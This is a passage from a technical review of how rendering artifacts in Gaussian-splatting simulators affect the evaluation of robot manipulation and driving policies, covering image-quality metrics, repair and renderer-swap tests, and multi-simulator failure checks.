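No real photographs exist from the shifted positions, so the researchers adjusted the detections from the real images for the shift and compared them with detections on the shifted render. Some of the disagreement may come from the shift itself. For example, a parked van might hide a previously visible car when the camera moves 2 metres to the left, and a real camera there would miss the car too. Lindström and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate such effects from poor rendering.

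Their mapping experiments suggest that unfamiliar viewpoints can matter more than the rendering. When they turned the car by 90 degrees, a version of MapTRv2 already trained on ordinary renders scored only 5.2 mAP on one set of locations, compared with 26.6 on real images from the original direction. Adding rendered views from turned cars to its training raised the score to 17.3, recovering more than half of the loss. Much of the original failure was probably a real weakness in the model, since its earlier training had included almost no views of roads from that angle.

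### Planners on rendered streets

A robot policy outputs movements, so it resembles a driving planner more than a detector. In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) tested two planners, UniAD and VAD, on real and rendered versions of the same recorded drives. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path three seconds ahead was 1.16 metres on real images and 1.24 metres on renders for UniAD, and 1.01 and 1.16 metres for VAD.

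The size of the gap depends on the renderer. *DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested UniAD on real frames and on renders from four simulators. UniAD's average error was 0.76 metres on the real frames and between 0.82 and 1.15 metres on the renders, an increase of 8 to 51 percent.

Two plans can have similar errors and still differ. If the plan from the real image is 1 metre to the left of the human's path and the plan from the render is 1 metre to the right, their errors are equal but the plans are 2 metres apart. Δ avoids this problem by comparing the two plans directly. The planners also receive the car's speed and other data that rendering doesn't change, so they may depend less on the images than expected.

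Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, measured both perception and planning in LTF, a planner that was trained only on real images and also outputs a map of the road, walkways and vehicles around the car. They scored the map by its overlap with the true one (mean intersection over union, or mIoU) and the plan by a driving score that penalises collisions and leaving the road and rewards progress and comfort. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

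| Images | Map overlap | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Real, recorded positions | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered with 3DGS, same positions | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rendered with 3DGS, shifted positions | 36.9 | 44.2 |

At the recorded positions, rendering reduced the model's map overlap by nearly a fifth but hardly changed its driving score, so a perception test alone would have greatly overstated the damage. At the shifted positions, the driving score fell sharply, although the map was about as accurate as before. Cao and colleagues conclude that most of this drop comes from the planner's sensitivity to unfamiliar situations rather than from rendering artifacts.

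Their benchmark results partly support this. PDM-Closed, a planner that receives the true positions of other road users and no images, can't be affected by bad rendering. Its score for staying on the drivable area fell from 98.8 at the recorded positions to 90.6 at the shifted ones, and LTF's fell by a similar amount, from 79.5 to 70.2, so the shifted positions are evidently harder for any planner. But on a measure of how close the car comes to a collision, PDM-Closed fell from 93.5 to 86.6, while LTF fell nearly three times as far, from 95.1 to 75.6. Either rendering errors or LTF's unfamiliarity with the positions could explain the extra fall. The researchers discarded poor reconstructions before the test, so the results don't show how those would affect the scores.

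Ljungbergh and colleagues found an indirect test for situations that have no real frames. They inserted a stationary car into the planner's lane in the reconstructed scene. UniAD, without its usual corrective step, crashed in 88 percent of these runs. But its own detector found the car in 97 percent of the frames at 5 to 15 metres, and a simple rule that braked for the detected car crashed in only 10 percent of runs. The rendered images evidently contained enough information to avoid a crash, so the planner is the more likely cause. The test doesn't fully rule out the renderer, because an artifact could disturb the planner without hiding the car. The test is also hard to apply to a VLA that outputs only actions. A separate detector could check whether the cup is recognisable in the render, but it can't show how the policy responded.

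### What image-quality scores measure

Quality scores rate only the images, without using the policy. The first three in the table, as defined in *Measurable Semantic 3D Gaussian Splatting with Joint Region and Depth Supervision* (2026), require a real photograph from the same pose.

| Score | What it measures | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | The average squared pixel error, on a logarithmic scale | Higher |
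| SSIM (structural similarity index) | How well local brightness, contrast and structure match | Higher |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | The difference between two images' features in a pretrained neural network | Lower |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | The difference between the feature statistics of a set of renders and a set of real photographs, which need not share poses | Lower |
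| No-reference scores, such as NVS-SQA | A neural network's estimate of quality, without any real photograph to compare | Higher |

Image-quality metrics such as PSNR can miss errors that matter for robots. If every pixel is wrong by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the PSNR is 26 dB. It is also 26 dB if the image is perfect except for a floater that covers 1 percent of the pixels and is wrong by 0.5 there. The first image is slightly too bright, but the floater in the second might be exactly where the gripper should close.

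*MS-GS* (2025) shows that PSNR and SSIM drop steeply when a render is misaligned with the photograph by only a few pixels, while DreamSim, a score modelled on human perception, barely changes. The paper treats this as an advantage of DreamSim, since the shift doesn't make the image look worse. For a robot that has to pick up a pen, however, a shift of a few pixels could matter more than a loss of visual quality.

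FID doesn't need matching poses, so it can be used on views that nobody photographed. But it also changes with the content of the images. When Lindström and colleagues turned the car by 90 degrees, the FID rose from 54 to 127, even though they noticed no clear deterioration in the renders.

The choice of views also affects the score. In two of the outdoor scenes that Jia and Appia tested, one splatting method scored better on photographs close to the training views, and another scored better on the withheld sector. A team that picks a reconstruction by its score on frames from the scan could therefore pick the worse one for the views its robot reaches.

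Despite these problems, the scores did track how BEVFormer reacted to rendered images. Lindström and colleagues averaged detection agreement over each driving sequence and plotted it against PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID. Agreement was higher in sequences with better scores on each metric. LPIPS and FID had the strongest relationship with agreement and the fewest outliers, which suggests that perceptual similarity matters more to this detector than exact pixel values. A version of BEVFormer adapted to rendered images was less sensitive to low quality, so the relationship depends on the model as well as the images.

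### Can a score decide which scenes to trust?

Nishizawa and colleagues tested whether quality scores could replace real trials in a new scene by predicting whether the simulation would rank two policies in the same order as the real robot. They used five of the altered versions of each of their three scenes: the two with ceiling holes and the three fitted to fewer images. Testing three tasks for each version gave 45 decisions.

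The rule predicts a wrong ranking if a scene's score is below a threshold, and otherwise treats the simulation as reliable. The researchers set a separate threshold for each task using the real results from two scenes, then applied it to all versions of the third. This imitates a team that has tested its robot in two rooms and wants to know whether a simulation of another room is reliable. If the rankings in the first two scenes were all correct, they provide no basis for a threshold, and the rule always treats the third as reliable.

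The table gives the number of correct decisions out of 15 per task. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS use scan photographs that the researchers left out of the reconstruction. The researchers also ran NVS-SQA, which needs no photographs, on views from the simulated robot's cameras.

| Method | Cup | Tape | Pen | Total of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the simulation | 8 | 12 | 15 | 35 |
| SSIM | 8 | 9 | 15 | 32 |
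| PSNR | 8 | 8 | 15 | 31 |
| NVS-SQA, scan views | 7 | 8 | 15 | 30 |
| NVS-SQA, robot views | 12 | 2 | 15 | 29 |
| LPIPS | 8 | 5 | 15 | 28 |

Trusting every scene would have worked better than using any of the scores. The perfect results for the pen task aren't evidence that any of the methods work, because the simulation never ranked those policies wrongly and every method trusted it.

On the tape task, all three wrong rankings occurred in the TX-G2 scene. When TX-G2 was the test scene, the other two scenes contained no wrong tape rankings, so every rule classified TX-G2 as trustworthy and missed all three errors. In the other scenes, the scores could only raise false alarms. NVS-SQA on robot views did so in 10 of the 12 cases where the ranking was correct.

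That score succeeded only on the cup task, where it led to 12 correct decisions, compared with 8 for blind trust. One would hope for this result from a score that rates the views the policy receives, but the tape results show that the score isn't reliable.

NVS-SQA on scan views did better at predicting whether all three task rankings in a scene would be correct. It was right for 13 of 15 scene versions, compared with 6 for trusting every version and 9 for rejecting every version. This is the best result for a quality score in the study, but it mostly depends on telling three scenes apart. All five versions of the Duo scene ranked every task correctly, none of the five Flat versions did, and only one of the five TX-G2 versions did. With so few scenes, a score can separate the good ones from the bad by luck, and the researchers made this more likely by trying five scores.

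The NVS-SQA scores also changed little when the reconstruction got worse. The clean scenes' scores differed by up to 0.224, while fitting a scene to fewer images changed its score by at most 0.060 and raised it in five of nine cases.

### Why quality tracked one gap and not the other

Lindström and colleagues compared image quality with a detector's response to the same images. Nishizawa and colleagues compared it with which of two policies performed better. A defect can eliminate most of a policy's successes without changing which policy is better, as the larger ceiling hole did in the Duo pen task. Nishizawa and colleagues count that ranking as reliable, so they would mark a score that rejected the scene as wrong, even though rejecting it would have been right for a team searching for failures.

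Some of the wrong rankings also could not have been detected by any image score. Five of the ten came from the cup task in the Flat scene, where the simulation ranked the two policies wrongly even with unaltered images. Those policies practically tied on the real robot, so even the correct order is uncertain.

The driving study had far more variety, since it covered 111 scenes with many different levels of image quality. Its test was also easier, because a correlation only requires quality and agreement to rise together. A decision rule needs a threshold that works in new scenes, and Lindström and colleagues didn't test whether their scores could provide one.

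The location of the test views probably mattered too. The driving scores came from the same frames that the detector processed. Most of the robot scores came from frames of the scan, but the robot policies acted on close-up fisheye images, where the same defects can look much larger.

Comparing quality scores with Δ on individual wrist-camera frames would be closer to the driving study. It would require robot recordings with known object positions but no new rollouts, and it would give a separate measurement for every frame instead of one ranking per scene and task.

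## Does the failure survive when the picture is repaired or rendered another way?

A team can find out whether an artifact caused a simulated failure by changing only the image and running the policy again. Simulators make this easy because they can repeat a rollout from exactly the same start with the same random numbers. These tests need no robot time, and they can show what caused a failure in the simulator, but not whether the real robot would succeed.

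### Repairing the suspect region

In the invented example of the cup near the base of the arm, the team suspects that the missing ceiling causes the failures. They film the ceiling, add it to the reconstruction and rerun the scenario with the same seeds, objects, collision shapes, policy and time limit. If the failures disappear, the missing ceiling was necessary for them.

The repair depends on the defect. A floater only needs deleting, because the surface behind it is usually intact. A hole needs new content, ideally from new photographs of the missing area. Refitting the whole scene to the old and new photographs together would change every Gaussian slightly, so the failures might stop because the tabletop got sharper, not because the ceiling was repaired. The team can avoid this by freezing the old Gaussians and fitting only the new ones. If the collision surface comes from the reconstruction,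 as it does for Jain and colleagues, the team should keep the old surface during the test, or the contacts will change along with the picture.

One objection is that a repair can change the task. Someone who deletes a blob above the table may delete a real cable, and a darker patch of tabletop can make a white cup easier to find. There are several ways to guard against this:

- Protect the area around the task. When Nishizawa and colleagues cut holes in their ceilings, they left untouched the table's footprint plus a 40-millimetre margin and everything within 60 millimetres of its surface.
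- Compare the repaired scene with real photographs. A good repair brings the render closer to them.
- Try a second repair, such as a grey ceiling instead of a white one. If both cure the failures, the choice of filling probably doesn't matter.
- Make a sham repair, an equally large edit to a harmless part of the background. It shows how many outcomes change just because some pixels did.

### Eighty seeds before and after a repair

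Suppose the policy fails on 60 of 80 seeds in the flawed scene. The team repairs the ceiling and reruns the same seeds. The repair fixes 45 of the failures and causes 3 new ones.

| | Fails after repair | Succeeds after repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails before repair | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Succeeds before repair | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 18 | 62 | 80 |

The failure rate falls from 60 in 80 (75 percent) to 18 in 80 (22.5 percent). McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a change, using only the seeds whose outcome changed. If the repair had no effect, each of these 48 seeds would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other. The test statistic is

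χ² = (45 − 3)² / (45 + 3) = 36.75

Chance alone would give a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, and a value above 36.75 about once in a billion times. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall in the failure rate is 40 to 65 percentage points.

An effect this large would be obvious without pairing the seeds, but a smaller one might not be. Suppose a repair removes 12 failures and introduces 2, reducing the total from 30 to 20. A test that ignores the pairs gives *p* ≈ 0.12, while McNemar's exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.013.

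Success totals are sometimes enough to show a difference without per-seed results. In Nishizawa and colleagues' pen task in the Duo scene, the larger ceiling hole cut the better policy's successes from 25 to 7. The exact test gives *p* of at most about 0.002, regardless of which seeds changed.

The runs before the repair need fresh seeds. A search picks scenarios partly because the policy was unlucky in them, so if the team used the search's rollouts as those runs, the failure rate would tend to fall even if the repair did nothing.

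### The 18 failures that remain

These results don't show that the 15 persistent failures reflect genuine weaknesses in the policy or that the repair caused the 3 new ones. After the repair, the policy fails on 25 percent of the seeds that failed before and 15 percent of those that succeeded, a difference that could easily be chance. The seeds may differ only in the policy's random noise, in which case no seed is inherently harder than another.

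It is safer to treat the 18 failures as a single failure rate of 22.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 15 to 33 percent. A few of the 45 cured failures might have become successes anyway through the same randomness, so the net fall of 42 is a better estimate of the harm the hole did.

The team can then compare the 22.5 percent with the policy's failure rate when the cup starts elsewhere. If the policy also fails about 20 percent of the time elsewhere, this scenario is no longer unusually hard, and the hole explains nearly all of what the search found. If it fails only 5 percent of the time elsewhere, something else makes this scenario difficult, perhaps a joint limit, a contact error, a second artifact or a real visual weakness.

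Recordings of the 18 rollouts can narrow down the cause. If the arm still freezes when the camera points at a flawed part of the scene, another artifact may be responsible, whereas a cup sliding out of a good grasp suggests a physics error.

### Inserting the artifact into a clean scene

Repairing the artifact tests whether it was necessary for the failures. The result is most informative alongside a second test, which inserts the artifact into a clean scene where the policy normally succeeds to see whether it is sufficient to cause them.

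| Repair cures the failures | Insertion causes failures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The artifact can cause the failures by itself |
| Yes | No | The artifact does harm only in combination with something in the original scene, such as the cup's position |
| No | Yes | The artifact is harmful, but the original scene has another cause that is also sufficient |
| No | No | The artifact is probably harmless, and the cause lies elsewhere |

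The artifact must appear at the same point in the task and cover about the same part of the image as in the original scene. Testing with a floater behind the robot would not show whether a floater in front of the gripper causes the failure.

Nishizawa and colleagues' manipulation experiments, which insert artifacts into the scene, also show how hard it is to generalise from one artifact. They tested three versions of the floaters, each with eight clusters in a different height band above the table and at least 10 millimetres from the table and objects. But the versions also differ in the floaters' horizontal positions, sizes and colours, so the results can't show whether height matters. The warped table is a single random arrangement of domes, some of which overlap and may form a bulge higher than the 30-millimetre limit for one dome. Measuring how harmful floaters are in general would require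 inserting many different sets.

### Swapping one layer at a time

Often nobody knows which part of the picture is at fault. The team can then replace one layer of the scene at a time and rerun the same seeds:

- **Background:** use a second scan of the room, or a plain hand-built room.
- **Objects:** replace the texture and visible shape of the cup but keep its collision shape, mass and friction.
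- **Robot:** replace a splatted arm with a mesh of the same arm.
- **Lighting:** match the lamp on the meshes to the light in the scan, add missing shadows, or correct the colours.

Such swaps are possible only if the physics doesn't depend on the pictures. *LEGS* (2026), a system that trains policies for humanoid robots in splatted scenes, computes motion in one program and draws it in another. It can therefore record a motion once and redraw it with other backgrounds and objects to produce training data. A team diagnosing a failure could replay the failed rollout with each layer replaced in turn and see at which frame the policy's actions start to differ. To find out whether the task then succeeds, the team has to let the policy control the robot again, because the first different action changes the images that follow.

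Zhang and colleagues removed only the colour correction from their simulator. In block pushing, this raised the ranking error (MMRV) from 0.108 to 0.354, while using the wrong friction left it almost unchanged.

Verma and colleagues changed the objects and the background of their robot cell together. Testing the better objects in the default room and the default objects in the better room would help to separate the two effects. Anyone with a suitable computer could run these tests, because the team aligned both rooms to the same coordinates and released all the files. At 200 rollouts per combination, the tests would take 400 rollouts. The object layer would still combine appearance with size, mass and friction, and separating these would require a further swap.

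The hardware test by Jain and colleagues, in which rendered images cut success by about 25 percent, also swapped one layer, replacing the simulated arm with a real one. The objects remained in the simulator, which also judged success, so the test removed errors in simulated arm motion but not in simulated contact between the gripper and the objects.

### Changing the renderer but not the physics

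A renderer swap keeps the simulated world the same but draws it by a different method, for example by ray tracing a textured mesh instead of blending Gaussians. If the failure disappears, it depended on how the first renderer draws the scene. Popping, haze from faint Gaussians and hard edges around objects are possible causes. If the failure persists, these causes become less likely.

This method can also test whether a study's conclusions depend on the rendering. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026), a benchmark of how much everyday knowledge VLAs retain, ran some of its tests twice, once with the simulator's default graphics and once with real photographs as backgrounds and more realistic textures. Both times, the models did better on colours and shapes than on emotions and other attributes, and Magma stayed ahead of OpenVLA and π0. These broad patterns could match even if different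 rollouts failed.

The main objection to swapping renderers is that two renderers working from the same video share its defects. Jain and colleagues, for example, took the mesh and colours for their ray-traced scenes from the splatted reconstruction, so a missing wall or a wrongly coloured table would probably appear in both versions. This was reasonable for their purpose of comparing levels of visual quality, but a check on a suspicious failure done this way would miss any errors introduced during filming.

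Shared errors can also come from something other than the picture. In Verma and colleagues' block-stacking task, MolmoAct2 scored higher in both copies than on the real robot, probably because both use the same simulated arm. The real robot scored zero in 13 of 20 trials, but no simulated trial did. The researchers tried different gripper-pad friction, camera exposures and controller settings, but none of these changes closed the gap.

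A shared cause can make two renderers produce false failures in the same scenes much more often. For example, suppose each renderer produces a false failure in 30 percent of the scenes that the real robot would handle. If their errors are unrelated, both fail in only 9 percent of these scenes. If a defect in the video makes both fail in 20 percent of the scenes, and their remaining errors are unrelated, both fail in about 21 percent.

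The best remedy is a second source of images. A new scan along a different path, with the camera held lower and pointed at the ceiling, will probably have holes and floaters in other places. It would take a few minutes of filming and less than an hour in total, based on the timings of Jain and colleagues.

A second renderer also has its own defects, so a failure that occurs only there proves nothing about the first. The team can check for these defects by running scenarios in which the real robot is known to succeed. If the policy often fails these scenarios in the second renderer, that renderer's result on the suspicious scenario is worth little. Counting only failures that occur in both renderers can also discard genuine ones. If each renderer independently reveals 80 percent of genuine failures, this rule would discard 36 percent of them.

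### Keeping the camera in supported views

The team can move a fixed camera to the nearest supported view and rerun the scenario. A wrist camera moves with the arm, so the team can only choose starting positions that normally keep it within supported views, or exclude the rollouts in which it leaves them.

Excluding rollouts with unsupported frames can mislead, because a policy that is already failing often moves the robot off course, which may take the camera outside the supported views. The order of events can settle some cases. If the robot knocked over a cup before the first unsupported frame, that frame didn't cause the accident.

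For the other cases, the team can save the simulator's state just before the camera leaves the supported views and restart from there many times, with the original image and with a repaired one. Both versions then share the same history, so the team needs fewer rollouts to detect an effect.

Failures that occur only outside the supported views are still ambiguous. The image there may be bad, or the policy may never have learned what to do from such an angle, which would also be a problem on the real robot. Restricting the test to supported views helps locate these failures, but distinguishing the two explanations requires a repaired image or a real photograph.

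### MultiSim: searching in two simulators at once

Driving researchers have gone further than roboticists in comparing simulators automatically. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* introduced MultiSim, which searches for roads on which a lane-keeping model (a neural network that steers a car using camera images) drives out of its lane. MultiSim runs each proposed road in two simulators at once. It gives higher scores to roads on which the car strays far from the centre of its lane by similar distances in both simulators, and to roads that differ from earlier ones.

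The study used three simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, which differ in graphics and physics. It searched for failures in two of them and checked the results in the third. A failure counted as valid if it recurred in the simulators left out of the search. On average, 47 percent of failures were valid when the search used one simulator, compared with about 70 percent when it used two.

Part of this improvement follows from the design, because MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two simulators and needed to recur in only one more. The share of valid failures also varied widely around the average. With BeamNG and Donkey as the pair, 99 percent of one model's failures were valid, but only about 25 percent of another's. Using two simulators didn't always produce more valid failures. For one model, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair, along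 with many more invalid ones. A robotics team could therefore search in one renderer and check the results in another afterwards, which the paper recommends at a minimum.

The study's examples of disagreement show that invalid failures can have very different causes. In BeamNG, the car often moved into the wrong lane after a sharp curve near the end of the road. The researchers suspect that the model reacted to how the simulator draws the road's end. In Udacity, the car steered less sharply than in the other simulators, which is a difference in physics.

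The researchers also trained a classifier to predict which roads the simulators would disagree on. These lay mostly near the boundary between roads where the car passed and roads where it failed. Small differences decide the outcome there, so a genuine failure near the boundary may not recur in another simulator.

### Digital siblings and a small physical car

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) took a different approach, called digital siblings. They search for test roads separately in BeamNG and Udacity, then run each simulator's roads in the other. They group the roads by number of turns and sharpest curve, and multiply the two simulators' failure rates for each group. If the car always fails in one simulator and never in the other, the product is zero. This removes many false alarms, but also any genuine failure that only one simulator can reproduce.

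They compared the results with those from a third simulator, a digital twin (simulated copy) of a particular physical car, a 1:16-scale electric model. The test covered three lane-keeping models, each in two versions, one trained on ordinary simulator images and the other on images that a neural network had made to look like photographs.

In four of the six cases, the two simulators' combined failure rates correlated better with the twin's than either simulator's rates did alone. For one model, the correlation was 0.71 for the combined rates, 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity. In another case, the combined rates correlated less well than either simulator's.

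When Biagiola and colleagues replaced the failure rates with how far the car strayed from its lane, the combination correlated less well with the twin's failure rates than BeamNG alone in all six cases, usually by a small margin. But the combination was at least as good as BeamNG at predicting which groups of roads would cause failures in the twin. The researchers conclude that combining simulators reduces the risk of relying on the worse one.

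Neither study checked its failures in a physical car. *Simulator Ensembles* assumes that a failure in all three simulators reveals a true defect in the model, and Biagiola and colleagues use the twin as a substitute for the car. Earlier research gives some support for this substitution, since three models steered similarly in the twin and the real car, but it doesn't show that they leave the lane on the same roads in both. Both studies measure validity by agreement between simulators, not by agreement with a real car.

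*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compared manipulation policies in three simulators and on a real robot. When the appearance of the scene changed, two of the simulators ranked π0.5 first, but GR00T N1.7, a newer version of Nvidia's VLA, did best on the robot. The order of the top two is uncertain because there were so few real rollouts, but the example shows that a majority vote among simulators can pick the wrong policy even when they use different software.

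### Making sure that nothing else changed

All of these tests assume that the two versions differ only in the part the team changed on purpose. Verma and colleagues enforce this with a configuration gate, a program that compares the settings of two sets of runs before anyone may compare their scores. It checks nine properties:

- the maximum number of steps
- the number of actions the policy returns at a time
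- the height of the top camera
- the version of the object placement
- the placement setting for each policy
- the physical robot station that the simulation copies
- a filter that stops the gripper's fingers colliding with each other
- the limits on the joint commands
- the number of solver steps

If any of them differs, the program rejects the run and prints the reason.

During the study, the gate rejected six complete runs of the default copy that had used the wrong camera height. The mistake did not show in the scores, and anyone who noticed unusual results in those runs could easily have blamed the reconstruction.

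The gate can check only what the simulator logs. The log omits the small random shifts in the objects' starting positions, so a group of runs from an experiment with different shifts passed the gate. The researchers recognised these runs and left them out of the results.

Scores can also vary between runs with the same settings. Verma and colleagues repeated some of their tests with settings that passed the gate, using 20 trials each time. The average scores typically differed by about 1.5 points, and by 8.35 points in the worst case, on a task with a maximum score of 70. A team that reruns a scene only after repairing it could mistake such a difference for the effect of the repair, so it should also rerun the flawed scene with new seeds.

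A repair test should include checks of the policy's version, the seeds, the collision shapes and the object files. Comparing the first image of each rollout before and after the repair would add a check that doesn't depend on the log. The two images should match except where the repaired region is visible, whereas a camera at the wrong height would shift almost every pixel.

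## Can cleaner scenes or adapted policies make the artifacts stop mattering?

Better scenes and adapted policies reduce the harm from artifacts, but neither eliminates it. Taking more photographs is the safest fix because it adds nothing false to the scene. Generative repair makes renders look much more like photographs, but it fills unfilmed areas with guesses. Training a policy on simulated images makes it less sensitive to rendering errors, but the result is no longer the policy the team set out to test.

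### Filming more of the room

A wide lens and a planned route prevent many holes. Nishizawa and colleagues tilt eight of their nine views 55 degrees from the forward direction. Each view spans 45 degrees to either side of its centre, so the tilted views reach 100 degrees from forward, the edge of the 200-degree lens. Without the tilted views, five differences between policies were no longer significant in their simulated tests. To keep motion blur out of the fit, their software uses only the sharpest frame from each interval of the video. Jain and colleagues have the person filming move slowly and cover every visible surface. They also place a printed board with a known pattern in the room to give the software the true scale.

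Photographs contain no invented content, but they can record things that don't belong in the scene. If someone walks past during filming, the reconstruction blends them into the room as a half-transparent ghost. *ArtifactWorld* (Wang, Shi and Wu, 2026) lists this ghosting among nine kinds of splatting defect. Artifacts can also persist despite extensive photo coverage, a problem *GSFix3D* (2025) addresses.

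### Correcting exposure and constraining surfaces

In its simplest form, exposure compensation multiplies the rendered colour by a separate brightness factor *g* for each photograph. But doubling every colour in the scene and halving every *g* would fit the photographs equally well, so the scene can still come out too bright or too dark overall. Matching the scene to images from the robot's own cameras corrects this, and Zhang and colleagues did so with five such images. Neither correction can add an object to the scene. Nishizawa and colleagues do not compare results with and without exposure compensation.

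Other methods constrain the shape of the scene. The flat disks that Jain and colleagues use come from 2D Gaussian splatting, which adds two penalties to the photometric loss:

*L* = (image error) + λ₁*R*₁ + λ₂*R*₂

*R*₁ grows when the disks along a line of sight lie at different depths, and *R*₂ grows when a disk faces a different way from the surface around it. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty.

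A common form of *R*₁ multiplies the contributions of each pair of disks to a pixel by the distance between the disks. If a floater with opacity 0.4 hangs 40 centimetres in front of an opaque table, the penalty is 0.4 × 0.6 × 40 = 9.6, which pushes the fit to remove the floater. If the floater's opacity is 0.99, the penalty is only 0.99 × 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, because almost none of the table shows through. The penalty works better against haze than against solid blobs. It also acts only along the photographs' lines of sight, so it does nothing for unfilmed areas.

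The penalties can also distort real objects in the reconstruction, because they favour a single opaque surface on each line of sight, which is wrong for a glass jar with something inside it.

Nishizawa and colleagues use a related method, Gaussian Wrapping, which gives the Gaussians an orientation so that they follow surfaces more closely. They didn't repeat their experiments with ordinary 3DGS. Jain and colleagues write that 2D splatting leads to better policy evaluation, but their comparison of rendering methods is between splats and meshes, not between 2D and 3D splats. There is good reason to expect these methods to help, but no direct measurement of how much they change a policy's results.

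### Deleting floaters

Software can also delete floaters after the fit. *Demonstration Synthesis from a Single Scan via Gaussian Splatting* (Wang, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes GaussianFactory, which turns one video of a workspace into training demonstrations for a robot. It uses image masks to group the Gaussians by object and removes isolated floaters from each group. It then refits each object on its own pixels while keeping everything else frozen.

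Policies trained only on these demonstrations succeeded in 84 percent of 120 trials on a real arm. This shows that the cleaned scenes are good enough to train on, but the researchers didn't test the system without the clean-up, so it's not known how much the clean-up helped.

Deleting Gaussians can't add false content to a scene, but a rule that removes isolated ones might also remove part of a thin cable, and it will miss a floater that touches the table.

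### Generative repair

A generative model can fill in what the photographs lack. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *Difix3D+* on an image diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. They reasoned that rendering artifacts resemble a moderate amount of noise. On the model's scale of 0 to 1,000, a noise level of 200 worked best. At 600, the model removed the artifacts but also changed the picture's content, and at 10 it left most of the artifacts.

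To train the model, they made 80,000 pairs of flawed renders and real photographs, producing the flaws by fitting scenes to few photographs or stopping the fit early. The model receives a render and the nearest real photograph, and returns a cleaned image. Wu and colleagues use it twice:

- **During the fit.** Every 1,500 steps, they move the cameras a little further from the photographed positions, render and clean the new views, and add them to the training images. The corrections thus become part of the 3D scene.
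- **After the fit.** The model cleans each final render, which takes 76 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

The researchers tested the method on 28 scenes from DL3DV and 12 from Nerfbusters, both public video collections, and on 20 driving scenes. With 3DGS, the FID fell from 107 to 41 on DL3DV and from 114 to 42 on Nerfbusters, so the renders as a group looked far more like photographs. But PSNR, which measures how closely the renders match the real photographs, rose by only about 0.8 dB, which removes about a sixth of the squared error. When the researchers only cleaned the final renders of a neural radiance field, FID fell from 135 to 50 and PSNR rose by 0.1 dB.

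PSNR probably understates the improvement because it is so sensitive to small shifts. Still, a repaired image can look realistic without matching the actual room. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their model has to generate made-up detail, and sometimes larger areas, where the photographs show little, especially far from the photographed positions.

An area that the model invents can hide a real failure or cause a false one. Suppose nobody filmed a black monitor behind the robot, and the model fills that area with a white wall. A policy that would be confused by the real monitor then passes the test. If the model adds a second cup to an unfilmed shelf, the policy may reach for it and fail in a way it never would on the real robot.

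Cleaning each image separately also lets the invented parts change from frame to frame. *GSFixer* (2025) reports that two earlier methods, Difix3D+ and GenFusion, left frames less consistent with their reference views than the unrepaired frames had been. Its method uses a video model, which generates neighbouring frames together, and fills missing regions with "plausible content". This keeps an invented object, such as a shelf, in place as the camera moves, which makes it harder to spot.

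Two 2026 methods limit how much the generated images can change. Wang, Shi and Wu predict a heatmap of how badly each part of the video is damaged. Their model then rebuilds the damaged parts and copies detail from reference frames into the rest. In driving research, *ConFixGS* treats the generated images as candidate evidence instead of ground truth.

Wang, Shi and Wu's results also let us compare repair with extra filming. They fitted scenes to 5, 10 and 15 percent of the available frames, with and without their repair. The table shows the PSNR in dB on views left out of the fit.

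| Frames used | DL3DV: 3DGS | DL3DV: repaired | Mip-NeRF 360: 3DGS | Mip-NeRF 360: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.8 | 24.6 | 17.1 | 20.0 |
| 10% | 26.2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 22.6 |
| 15% | 27.8 | 28.3 | 22.4 | 23.8 |

Doubling the share of frames from 5 to 10 percent helped more than the repair did on both sets of scenes, and the repair helped less as the number of frames grew. The repair took nearly two hours per scene, while filming a room again takes minutes, so repair makes more sense when nobody can go back to the room.

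Wu and colleagues, and Wang, Shi and Wu, measured image quality but not how a robot policy responds. The nearest evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, who ran policies in Ctrl-World, a video model that generates the whole scene, including the results of the robot's actions. The model often hallucinated while the robot was handling objects, and it clearly misranked the policies. Repairing only a background is much easier, so the methods above may do better than this result suggests.

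A team that has to use generative repair can rerun the scenario with several different fillings. If the failure rate changes with the filling, the team can film the missing area.

### Limiting the search to what the photographs support

A visibility map records which parts of the scene appear in the photographs. The Nerfbusters repair method, from the same researchers as the Nerfbusters test scenes, uses such a map to delete pixels showing parts the photographs missed. Deleting pixels from a policy's input would create new holes, so a scenario search should use the map for scoring and leave the images unchanged.

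For each pixel of a simulated camera image, the software can check whether enough photographs contain the same surface from a similar direction. If they don't, or if there is no surface there at all, the pixel is unsupported. Let *u* be the share of unsupported pixels in an image. A wrist camera with a 200-degree lens will nearly always record a few, so a ban on them would reject almost every scene. The search can subtract a penalty instead:

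score = failure rate − λ*u*

With λ = 1, a scene with a 75 percent policy failure rate and 40 percent unsupported pixels scores 0.35. A scene with a 50 percent failure rate and 5 percent unsupported pixels scores 0.45, so the search ranks it higher.

*u* should come from the worst frame of a rollout, because an average over 600 frames would hide ten bad ones during the grasp. However, this also penalises genuine failures that send the robot off course. Every scene that Q-DEG credits includes at least one success, so the search can measure *u* only on the successful rollouts, which show the camera poses the task needs. This would miss artifacts that appear only in failed rollouts.

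The heatmap that Wang, Shi and Wu predict could serve as a similar but rough map of image damage. Its correlation with the measured damage is 0.58, which accounts for only a third of the variation. Predicting it also requires clean photographs at the start and end of each sequence.

This kind of penalty keeps the search away from places where the scene is unreliable, but a policy may have real weaknesses there too. The team can use the rejected scenes as a list of areas to film next.

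### Training the policy on simulated images

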